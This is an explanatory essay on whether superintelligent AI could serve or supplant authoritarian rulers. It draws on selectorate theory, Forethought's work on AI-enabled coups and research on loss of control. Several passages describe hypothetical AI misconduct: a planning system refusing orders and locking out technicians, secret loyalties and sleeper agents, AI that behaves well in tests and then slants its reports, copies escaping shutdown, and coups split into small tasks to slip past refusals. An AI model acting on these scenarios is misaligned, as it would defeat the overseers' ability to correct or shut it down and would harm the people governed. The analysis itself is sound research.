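# Could a superintelligent AI replace or transform an authoritarian government or world order?

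## What it would mean for an AI to be in charge

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. No such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one, and philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen to governments if they succeeded. They see two opposite possibilities for authoritarian governments. A dictator might use AI to rule without the generals and officials on whom every dictator so far has depended. Or AI systems that took over the work of ruling might end up with the power as well. The same country could go through both in turn.

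"Superintelligence" here has its older and much more demanding meaning, which differs from the US government's current use of the word. President Trump has relabelled AI in general as "super intelligence", and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department unit of that name meant to protect ordinary American AI technology from fraudsters and foreign states.

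An AI is *aligned* when it reliably does what the people directing it intend, and *misaligned* when it pursues aims they did not intend. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still serve bad aims, for example by faithfully running a tyrant's secret police.

An *authoritarian regime* is a government that voters cannot remove through free and fair elections. This includes juntas, one-party states and presidents who rig vote counts. Even authoritarian rulers need a *ruling coalition* of officers, officials and financiers whose support keeps them in office. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, and note that these people could also stage a coup. If AI could do their jobs, the ruler might need them less. AI might also make possible an *AI-enabled coup*, in which one person or a small group seizes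 power using AI that obeys them.

Last, a *rapid transition* is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that decades of progress happen within a few years. Speed matters because institutions adapt slowly. An officer corps that could adjust to powerful AI over forty years might have only four years to do so.

The best measurement of how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's staff access to internal data and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed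 roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At twice the old pace, twenty years of progress would still take ten, so a rapid transition would require the pace to keep rising. METR saw no major obstacle to that in the next twelve months, but had no confidence in this conclusion.

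No AI system is known to have governed a state, and the newest models are strong but uneven. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared recent models on tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Some experts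 nonetheless think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

### Two meanings of "new world order"

In diplomacy, a new world order is a change in the distribution of power among states. President George H. W. Bush used the phrase in roughly this way in 1990, as the Cold War ended. AI could cause such a change if one state's systems became far more capable than everyone else's. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world with one decision-making agency at the top, whether a state, a treaty body or an AI. A singleton might last because of *lock-in*, in which a regime or a set of values becomes nearly impossible to change.

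The phrase is also used in a conspiracy theory that a hidden elite already steers the world towards a single government, or secretly runs one. Different versions identify the elite as bankers, Freemasons, the Illuminati and, very often, Jews. This section deals only with the change among states. Believers in the conspiracy theory supply no evidence, because they treat missing proof as proof of concealment, so no observation could count against it. Serious work on AI and concentrated power does not support the theory either. It examines what identifiable governments and companies could do with machines that they are building largely in the open.

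### Whose choice prevails

If AI does much of the governing in a state, official titles and the number of decisions AI handles are not enough to establish who is in charge. For example, a minister who signs a thousand AI-drafted permits a day may only have delegated some paperwork.

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Resistance matters because an observer cannot tell whether the ruler or the AI is in control as long as they agree. The test for the *locus of control* is therefore whose choice prevails when they disagree, and whether the ruler can still correct the AI, replace it or switch it off.

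The test would be too easy to pass without the question about switching the AI off. An AI might defer to the ruler on every appointment and public ceremony while running copies of itself where the ruler's engineers cannot reach them. The ruler would win disputes only until an important one arose. The ruler must also be able to switch the AI off without causing more damage than the ruler would accept. If taxes, electricity and the army's supplies all run through the system, even a working off switch may be useless, because using it would disrupt all three.

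The test fails if an AI that supplies all of a ruler's information shapes what he wants, because the two then never disagree. Something similar can happen to people who keep a formal veto. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But that requirement is easy to meet. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If a general may overrule the system but never does, we can't tell which of them would prevail in a disagreement.

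To illustrate the test, suppose a president orders the army to leave a border province, but the AI system that plans the army's movements calculates that leaving is a mistake. There are five possible outcomes.

- The ruler commands obedient AI. The system reports its objection and moves the troops. A week later the president has engineers retrain it to be less cautious about withdrawals, and it does not resist.
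- The ruler is a *figurehead*, who keeps the title while someone or something else decides. The order comes back as a "phased redeployment" that leaves every soldier in place. The president signs it, because nobody left on his staff could plan a withdrawal without the system.
- AI has seized power. The system refuses, and the technicians who go to shut it down find that it has locked them out. This is an *AI takeover*: AI systems gain control against the will of the people who direct them.
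- AI was handed power. Two years earlier the president gave the system command of the army by decree and kept no means of revoking it. The officers obey the system, quite lawfully. This is a *handover*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had something like it in mind when he wrote, in an essay that VOA quoted, that "we should not be okay" with handing society to AI.
- Power stays dispersed. The general staff asks a rival company's model for a second opinion, the provincial governor goes to court, and half the troops leave, late. Neither the president nor the system gets its way reliably.

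In both the refusal and the irrevocable decree, the AI prevails and the president cannot undo it, though the AI reaches that position differently in each case. If the president could still revoke the decree, he would have delegated authority but kept control. Humans may also lose control without any single seizure of power. In *gradual disempowerment*, they lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, in culture and in the state.

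If the president is only a figurehead, the real decision-maker may be a person rather than the AI. Engineers could have built a *secret loyalty* into the planning system, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user. In that case the engineers, or whoever pays them, would be in charge, and the AI would still be a tool.

### Gaining power and losing it

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows that AI could gain power without people losing any. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Someone always loses when power-over is illegitimate, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and her patients can also do more than before.

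The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. This argument concerns power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals. The conclusion that humans will be worse off concerns power-over, the ability to control others, and needs further premises.

People could also lose different things. Bales calls illegitimate power over people *domination*, the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life *incapacitation*, and humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation *disenfranchisement*. A dictator with obedient AI would dominate his subjects, and perhaps incapacitate them too. Yet humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised, since Bales's definition counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. Even so, "humans remain in control"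 would describe this world poorly, because only one person has control. If AI then displaced the dictator, humanity would be disenfranchised, though his former subjects might notice little change. Bales remarks in passing that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different case from the loss of democratic control.

As for the missing premises, much depends on whether AI systems have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which reach over long periods and large scales. A trading system built to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, has such a goal, while one built to advise on a single trade within the next minute does not. To gain by dominating people, AI must also be capable enough to overpower them but limited enough to need their labour or be vulnerable to their interference, and force must serve it better than trade. That balance is unnecessary for an AI with unlimited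 ambitions, which could simply take the resources that people live on. Bales considers the existing arguments for these strong premises speculative and the matter unsettled. He mostly assumes that AI will gain power and examines what would follow, so his paper does not support any particular probability of takeover.

People can lose control without an AI gaining it, just as an AI can gain power without anyone losing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be achieved, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must also be able to revise those goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and their subordinates' goals must be sufficiently aligned with their own. A ruler could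 fail to meet any of these conditions. For instance, if his AI filters the reports he reads, he has lost the ability to sense what is happening, even if the AI carries out his orders promptly. An AI can also have control in this sense without being conscious, because the paper requires only that its behaviour be sufficiently goal-directed.

On this account, asking whether control was lost only makes sense if we also ask who lost it and at what level. When a truck driver steals his load, he is in control and the delivery company is not. When the *Titanic* sank, several people lost control and nobody gained it. The captain lost the ship and his life, the company failed to deliver its passengers, and some survivors still reached America, but late and without their luggage.

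Software can produce the same result. Chin and colleagues describe two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a single book cost more than 23 million dollars and no sale was possible. Neither seller had chosen that price. A president's planning system and his generals' systems could drive each other into a war in much the same way, and the president, the generals and the citizens would all lose control at once, even though no machine ruled them. So when we test for the locus of control, the answer can be "nobody". This differs from dispersed power, where several parties each keep some ability to get what they want.

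Institutions that use separate AI systems can also be less independent than they appear. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. If the ministries, the courts and the opposition all rely on a few similar models, they risk *correlated failure*, in which many copies of one system fail or defect together because they share a flaw.

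The definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that it counts people who miss a train as having lost control, and it implies nothing about how likely any political outcome is. It is useful for making vague claims precise. For example, "the regime lost control to AI" might mean that the ruler can no longer dismiss a general, that the coalition can no longer dismiss the ruler, or that no human can any longer change the country's course.

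### What can count as evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence serving a dictator, so all the evidence is indirect. Theory comes first, and covers what a ruler gains by replacing his supporters with machines, how those machines might come to rule, and whether one such order could cover the world. Its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. History follows, with rulers who lost power to their servants and elites whom new technology displaced, though none of those servants could be copied rapidly in huge numbers. In experiments, researchers can give today's AI models conflicting instructions and record whom they obey, but the settings are artificial and the models fall short of superintelligence. Observations of governments that use AI, and of the AI agents that disobeyed their operators in 2026, involve real stakes but lack the control of a laboratory. Scenarios and forecasts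 then record what informed people expect, which is evidence about the future only to the extent that those people have a good record. Moral argument comes last because it addresses a different question, whether being ruled by an AI would be better or worse than being ruled by a dictator.

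## Theory: what a ruler gains when AI replaces supporters

Suppose a dictator gave the jobs of his ruling coalition to AI that was aligned with him. His gain would depend on how much money he had been spending on the coalition's members and what other burdens they had placed on him.

### Why no dictator rules alone

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern so many. He reasoned that because the governed could always overpower their governors, governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true of even the most despotic and military governments. A Roman emperor could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to persuade his guards to enforce his orders.

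Hume used "opinion" to mean beliefs about the public interest and about who has a right to power and property. He thought that self-interest and fear only reinforced these beliefs. A tyrant is frightening because other people obey him, since he could hurt very few people alone. An army of machines under his personal command would let him frighten people without first convincing anyone.

Selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in 2003, gives self-interest a much larger role. In a later version, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country into four nested groups: all its residents, the *selectorate* of residents who have a real say in choosing the leader, the ruling coalition, and the leader. The leader raises revenue and spends it on public goods,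 which benefit everyone, and on private goods, which only coalition members receive. In slightly simplified notation, the leader's budget is

R + T(g) ≥ pg + Wz

Here R is revenue that requires little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid, and T(g) is tax revenue. The quantity of public goods is g and their price is p. The coalition has W members, and each receives z in private goods. Tax revenue depends on g because healthy, mobile and well-informed people produce more for the leader to tax. The leader keeps whatever is left. Since W multiplies only the private payments, a leader with a small coalition can reward its members well and still keep a lot.

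According to a talk on the theory, Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the leader has to make z just large enough that coalition members wouldn't be better off defecting to a rival. The rival can promise to spend the entire budget on his backers, but once in power he will choose a new long-term coalition, which may not include a defector. If the selectorate has S members, a defector's chance of being included is only W/S. Supporters therefore settle for less than the rival's opening offer.

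Democratic leaders, who need large coalitions, stay in office about half as long on average as autocrats, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. The theory predicts this, but democracies differ from dictatorships in many other ways that might also explain it.

Dictators who favour loyalty also get worse administration. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler choosing a chief minister. A competent vizier is better at telling a serious plotter from a hopeless one, so he also knows when he is likely to gain from betraying the ruler. Weak rulers have the most to fear from this, so they hire loyal but mediocre ministers. Threats don't solve the problem, because a dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives the treason. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model" and warned that such models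 give a rough idea of how things work but are often useless for precise forecasts. The same caution applies to selectorate theory.

An AI aligned with the ruler would free him from this trade-off. It could work out which general was capable of a successful coup, and it would tell the ruler instead of selling the information to the general. A human vizier may also want the throne for himself, a possibility that the political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two co-authors are adding to a newer model. The aligned AI, by assumption, has no such ambition.

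### An illustration: who loses first

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler has revenue of 100 a year and needs 100 supporters, each of whom costs 0.5 to keep loyal. He spends 50 on them and keeps 50. AI then takes over the work of 90 supporters. If each supporter still costs 0.5, the remaining ten cost him 5 and he keeps 95.

But the price may not stay at 0.5. A simplified version of the defection condition shows why. It leaves out public goods and assumes that twice the money is worth twice as much to a supporter. Suppose the selectorate has 200 members, and supporters care about all future years together twice as much as about the present one. For a loyal supporter, 0.5 a year is then worth 0.5 now plus 1 for the future, or 1.5 in all. A rival who needs 100 supporters can offer each of them 1 now by spending the whole revenue on them. A defector has a one-in-two chance of staying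 in the new ruler's circle, so his future is worth only half as much, or 0.5. The rival's offer is therefore also worth 1.5, so 0.5 a year is just enough to keep a supporter loyal.

After automation, how much the ruler must pay each supporter depends on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys the ruler personally and would be useless to anyone who overthrew him, a rival still needs 100 people and can offer them no more than before, so the ruler still pays his ten remaining supporters 0.5 each. If the AI obeys whoever holds the office, a rival needs only ten people and can offer each of them 10, so the ruler has to pay each of his ten supporters about 3.45.

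| | People needed | Price of each | Total cost | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters only | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| AI that obeys the ruler personally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 95 |
| AI that obeys whoever holds office | 10 | 3.45 | 34.5 | 65.5 |

A ruler therefore has a strong reason to want AI that is loyal to him rather than to the state. If it serves the office, he must pay the last few indispensable people a great deal. On the same assumptions, a single irreplaceable engineer would cost him about 33. The table also leaves out the price of the AI. If the system cost 20 a year to run, a ruler who bought the version that serves the office would end up poorer than before, though he might still want it for its competent work.

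The 90 redundant supporters are the first to lose, giving up 45 in private payments between them. Ordinary citizens never received such payments, so they may notice nothing at this stage. The 90 will probably resist. Generals who expect a machine to replace them have a reason to obstruct it, or to remove the ruler while they still can, so the years just before the system works could be the most dangerous of his reign.

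The public loses later, once the coalition is small and private rewards cost the ruler less than roads and clinics that serve everyone. A ruler who lives off taxes on people's work still wants them healthy and educated, but this reason disappears if machines do the work.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. He reviewed explanations of why elites shared power and found that elites needed willing soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. He found little support for the idea that rulers gave way because citizens owned guns, since private gun ownership barely correlates with democracy across countries. Automation would weaken the military and economic reasons for sharing power at the same time. His paper combines other scholars' theories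 with forecasts about automation, and both are uncertain. If elites shared power partly because they came to believe in it, automation would not necessarily change that belief.

### Three risk factors for a coup

A ruler could use AI to keep power, and other people might use it to take power, including in a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledged that the AI of 2025 fell far short of this. It estimated that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Such AI would make coups easier in three ways.

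The most direct gain is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Obedient machines would remove that obstacle, and a leader could acquire them without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority if the two conflict. As commander-in-chief, the head of state has a legitimate reason to want his orders obeyed. After a coup, a leader could use AI to replace even his closest allies, so the people who helped him would have no lasting security.

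Secret loyalties are harder to detect. A chief executive could tell his company's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, including models eventually sold to an army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act on them. But the examples of deception that Forethought knew of in 2025 were basic, easy to discover and took a lot of technical work to produce. Detection may improve as quickly as concealment. Even then, outside auditors could miss a hidden loyalty if the company had stronger AI than they did or refused them access to the model's internals and training data.

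The last risk factor, exclusive access to the strongest systems, could arise even if nobody puts AI in the army. If AI takes over AI research, a company will no longer need to give hundreds of human researchers access to its best models. A handful of executives or officials could keep those models for themselves, and outsiders might not know how capable the models were. This would also make the other two risk factors worse. An executive could use the best models to give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else could find, and a president could ask them how to get loyal robots past the legislature.

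A head of state could combine these advantages with the legal powers he already has. In another of Forethought's scenarios, he takes personal control of a national AI project and uses it to win elections by landslides, prosecute opponents selectively and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign country. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. If robots already made up a large part of the army, he could skip most of these steps and order them to seize power for him.

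Officers might not need robots to seize power. Forethought imagines an army in which most people rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few senior officers with access to the best hacking tools break into the system and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is almost complete. Coups already often succeed because the plotters create the impression that they have won, and some have needed only a few battalions.

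Company leaders have no troops to command, so they would have to use military AI systems that are secretly loyal to them, hack military systems, or build their own force. In the scenario for building a force, a company automates its research and then its factories, and becomes enormously rich. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has his robots manufacture tiny drones that neutralise key military and government officials. He doesn't need the thousands of people a private army used to require, any of whom might have revealed the plan.

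Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts have been rare in mature democracies. Its scenarios for coups in such countries have no precedent and depend on machines that nobody has built. They show that a coup without human supporters is a coherent possibility, but they cannot show that anyone would complete every step, particularly with capable opponents watching.

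### Concentrating power without a coup

Hadshar thinks the focus on coups leaves out a lot. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she describes how a small group could end up making all the important decisions while every institution still existed in name.

One economic route is for a company or country with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI to grow faster than everyone else until it produces nearly everything, which Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world". It might also claim resources in space before anyone else could. She considers both routes speculative, and outgrowing the world would take a large and lasting lead. A more ordinary possibility is that AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, and the government starts to cater to them instead of its voters.

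Another route is what 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, which damages people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Companies could keep their progress secret. Events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the firms that built them, even if nobody intended this. Hadshar says this is the least studied part of her argument and doubts it would be enough by itself.

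She doesn't expect rich democracies to abolish the vote. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a United States in which nobody has a job and candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts. AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose those candidates. People are getting richer and see little reason to object, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. She thinks redistribution would not solve this, because people living on handouts can't go on strike.

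Such an oligarchy is still some way from a dictatorship. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her article, Hadshar notes that it is hard for one person to end up in charge without a power grab. She and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are, but their accounts are compatible because economic and epistemic changes could weaken a country's defences long before anyone tried to seize power.

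Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) makes the most general version of the argument. Ball works on the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, though he says the views are his own. Every state so far, he writes, has depended on large numbers of people to fight and police for it, run its offices and pay its taxes. Because the state needed their cooperation, they could bargain with it. If autonomous weapons supply the force, software runs the offices and data centres produce the revenue, a state may no longer need to bargain with them. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted that constitutional limits written on parchment could restrain power by themselves.

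Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found some evidence for the part about revenue when they tested how governments respond to the threat of revolution. Governments with plenty of oil money or aid tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. The cuts made sense for the rulers because free speech and free assembly are public goods that also help people organise a revolt. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and to democratise.

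Norway seems to be a counterexample, since it is rich in oil and democratic. It may be safe because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar raised the possibility that Norway is safe because it depends less on oil, which by her rough figures provides about 30 per cent of its revenue, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If that share matters most, a country whose economy ran almost entirely on AI would be worse placed to stay democratic than any of them. A handful of countries is too few to show which explanation is right. Oil is also an imperfect comparison, because a ruler with oil money still needs police, and AI might replace them.

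Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. He doesn't conclude that everyone should have unrestricted access to the strongest AI, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions of people would not be free either. So far he has offered more principles than mechanisms, and he says his team has more questions than answers. It will matter how any mechanisms he proposes would bind OpenAI, since Forethought lists the leaders of frontier AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

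### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

Some writers on AI risk go further than Ball and argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if a democracy built it and it was perfectly aligned. Whoever controlled the system could defeat the army and ignore the legislature, so elections would continue only with that person's permission. These writers see two ways to avoid this outcome. AI might progress slowly, with control spread so widely that no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one, or the AI itself might refuse to help anyone overthrow democracy.

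If one person controlled a system that could defeat all opponents, the conclusion would be hard to avoid, but it is doubtful whether anyone would get into that position. Several objections apply to the assumption that someone would, and to the milder claim that AI would free a dictator from depending on his coalition.

Data centres need chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, so a ruler who has dismissed his generals may now depend on technicians and foreign chip makers. The illustration above suggests that a few irreplaceable technicians could demand a great deal. Proponents of the argument reply that robots will eventually do this work too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost 18 dollars an hour to run and could cost less than one dollar after mass production, but concedes that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.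 Until they exist, the ruler has a smaller coalition with different members, but he still depends on one. Technicians may be easier to control than generals because they don't command troops, but they can still switch the machines off.

Rivals may have similar AI. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. But the field was already small in April 2025. By Forethought's count, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a difficult AI benchmark. A single company could gain a long lead if costs kept rising, if governments merged the companies' projects, or if the first company to automate AI research then improved its AI much faster than the others. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback from AI improving AI might be weak, in which case the other companies would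 catch up. Much of the disagreement about coups by company leaders is about whether one company could gain such a lead. This matters less for a sitting dictator, who can ban competing models at home. A foreign government with equally good AI might deter him from starting a war, but it would do little to stop him from replacing his generals.

Armies also adopt new technology slowly. Existing suppliers defend their contracts, procurement takes years and officers distrust what they don't understand. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this slowness worried her more than it reassured her. An army that had put off automation would have little practice in vetting AI, and a war could then force it to hurry. She added that a coup would require only a small part of the army to be automated, and that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. That example favours her argument, because few weapons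 programmes have had so much money or urgency. Still, slow adoption would give a ruler's coalition more time to see what was coming and to act, but it wouldn't make human soldiers necessary again.

Developers could train AI to refuse illegitimate orders, as Forethought recommends. It also recommends rules that AI should follow the law and never help to insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Such rules are hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. A plotter could also divide a coup into small tasks that look like lobbying or routine security work, and a chief executive could demand a version of the model without safeguards. Still, many people who would take power if it were easy won't spend years dismantling protections to get it, and other powerful people have reasons to stop those who try. Experiments can test how reliably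 current models refuse, but refusals offer limited protection if a model's owner can retrain it. Developers could make the refusal permanent, but then they couldn't correct it if they had specified it badly.

This remedy works much less well against a ruler who is already a dictator, because he makes the law and an AI that followed it would serve him. Forethought says its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, though many of the principles apply more widely.

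Finally, courts and legislatures could have AI of their own. A parliament with good systems could read every contract and audit every agency, which no parliament can do now. Its models would need to be about as strong as the executive's. If progress were fast, delays like those between a model's internal use and its public release today could leave parliament far behind. Parliament would also need a different supplier, because a secret loyalty in a shared model would compromise both sides. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed would work at AI speed.

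Even with excellent AI legal advice, a court needs someone to enforce its judgments. If all the country's weapons obey the president, better legal reasoning won't help the judges, so command of the machines matters more than access to the best advice. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through several officers or require several approvals. A democracy could write these rules into law before it buys the machines. In a dictatorship, only the officers and officials whom the ruler is trying to replace have the power to insist on such rules, and they lose that power once he no longer needs them.

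## Theory: how a ruler's AI could become the ruler

A dictator with aligned AI could dismiss most of the people who might overthrow him. But doing so would leave him exposed if the AI were misaligned, because those people would also be the best placed to protect him from it.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari advises dictators not to rush to embrace AI. He points out that autocrats have rarely been threatened by democratic revolutions but always by powerful subordinates, who killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors. An AI capable of running an empire would be a subordinate more powerful than the emperor, who would have no way to control it.

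Harari expects an AI to manipulate a ruler rather than revolt openly. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

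A dictator might take the risk anyway, because his human subordinates are dangerous too. *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary of the book, describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which he can either give decisive power to AI or keep depending on people he doesn't trust. AI could also give him closer control than people can. Harari notes that Romania's communist secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still couldn't watch everyone all the time. AI could analyse surveillance recordings without millions of staff. It might also make central planning work better than it did for Soviet officials, who had more information than they could process. But Harari adds that a dictatorship has few ways of correcting the AI's mistakes.

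The Roman comparison shows that whoever controls an autocrat controls his empire, but it doesn't show that an AI would seek that control, as a general who overthrows an emperor usually does. The contrast with democracy also weakens if the president, Congress and the courts all take advice from the same few models. A paranoid ruler may be as suspicious of the AI as of his ministers. In a speech on the same subject, Harari said that the only thing missing for an algorithmic takeover was enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

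### What the ruler cannot check

An economist would call the dictator a *principal* and the AI his *agent*. A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party delegates decisions to another whose interests or information differ from his own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 analysis of this problem to AI. They argued that delegation has three costs. The principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent pays to give assurances of good behaviour (called bonding), and some loss remains because the agent still doesn't decide exactly as the principal would. With AI, bonding means building in limits on what the system can do. A ruler who lets his AI do more without asking spends less on monitoring, but more can go wrong.

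An AI without ambition can cause such losses, because nobody can fully specify an objective. An AI agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Harari gave Spotmedia a much graver example. Facebook set its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site longer, and trial and error led them to promote hateful videos, which had this effect. Facebook's own researchers estimated that the algorithms had automatically played 53 per cent of all the videos people watched in Myanmar. The hatred they spread contributed to the massacres of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017.

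A ruler's control over his AI depends on what each of them knows, as well as on whether their aims match. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an idealised economic model in which a principal who knows everything the agent knows can design a contract that makes the agent serve him, even if their aims are opposed. If the two know different things, an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still act against his wishes. A ruler is therefore most exposed when his AI is misaligned and he can't tell what it knows or does. The more capable the AI is, the less he can tell. For example, he can see whether its plan for the harvest worked, but not whether it rejected a better one.

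*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) separates *hidden information*, about what the agent is like before it gets the job, from *hidden action*, what it does afterwards. A misaligned AI could exploit the first by behaving well in tests until the ruler gave it command of an army, and the second by shaping its own reports. The ruler also can't rely for long on tests that were sound when he ran them. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent can change after the principal has delegated to it, and the principal sees only the traces it leaves, not its internal condition. If the manufacturer updates the army's model every month, the ruler may soon be relying on a system he never examined.

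The number of decisions also makes oversight difficult. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) leaves open how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without becoming exhausted. If a hypothetical government ran 100,000 agents and each made ten important decisions a day, someone would have to check a million decisions daily. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the ruler would need more than 10,000 reviewers and would have rebuilt much of the bureaucracy he wanted to replace. About a hundred reviewers could check a random 1 per cent. They would uncover common misconduct but would miss a single decisive betrayal 99 times out of 100.

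### Whether a dictator can punish a machine

Dictators usually control unreliable agents through fear. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that this will work on AI and concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He takes the term *a-legality* from Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that the law can't classify as either legal or illegal. Veitch thinks the conduct of autonomous AI is starting to fall into this category, because AI agents are not legal persons and no sanction can motivate them.

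The police can arrest a seditious colonel and make him confess, but they can't put a program on trial, and it may meanwhile have copied itself or moved to a computer abroad. Borders offer little protection, as dictatorships know from hacking other countries. Veitch adds that AI can only simulate the loyalty and sense of sacrifice that strong regimes rely on. Finally, he argues that a regime that justifies itself by delivering economic growth has to adopt AI to keep growing, but AI delivers growth partly by making workers unnecessary. The regime then has more disaffected citizens and can't coerce the AI that caused their discontent.

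Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. A ruler needs his AI to act reliably, whether or not it feels loyal. He also has powers over software that no king had over a duke. He can put the same model through thousands of staged coups, and retrain or delete it if he dislikes the results. The strongest systems currently need large data centres, which soldiers can find and occupy. These powers are useful only if the model can't tell a staged coup from a real one and no copy has escaped. Veitch's economic argument would apply even if the AI obeyed perfectly, although an obedient robot police force might be able to contain the discontent.

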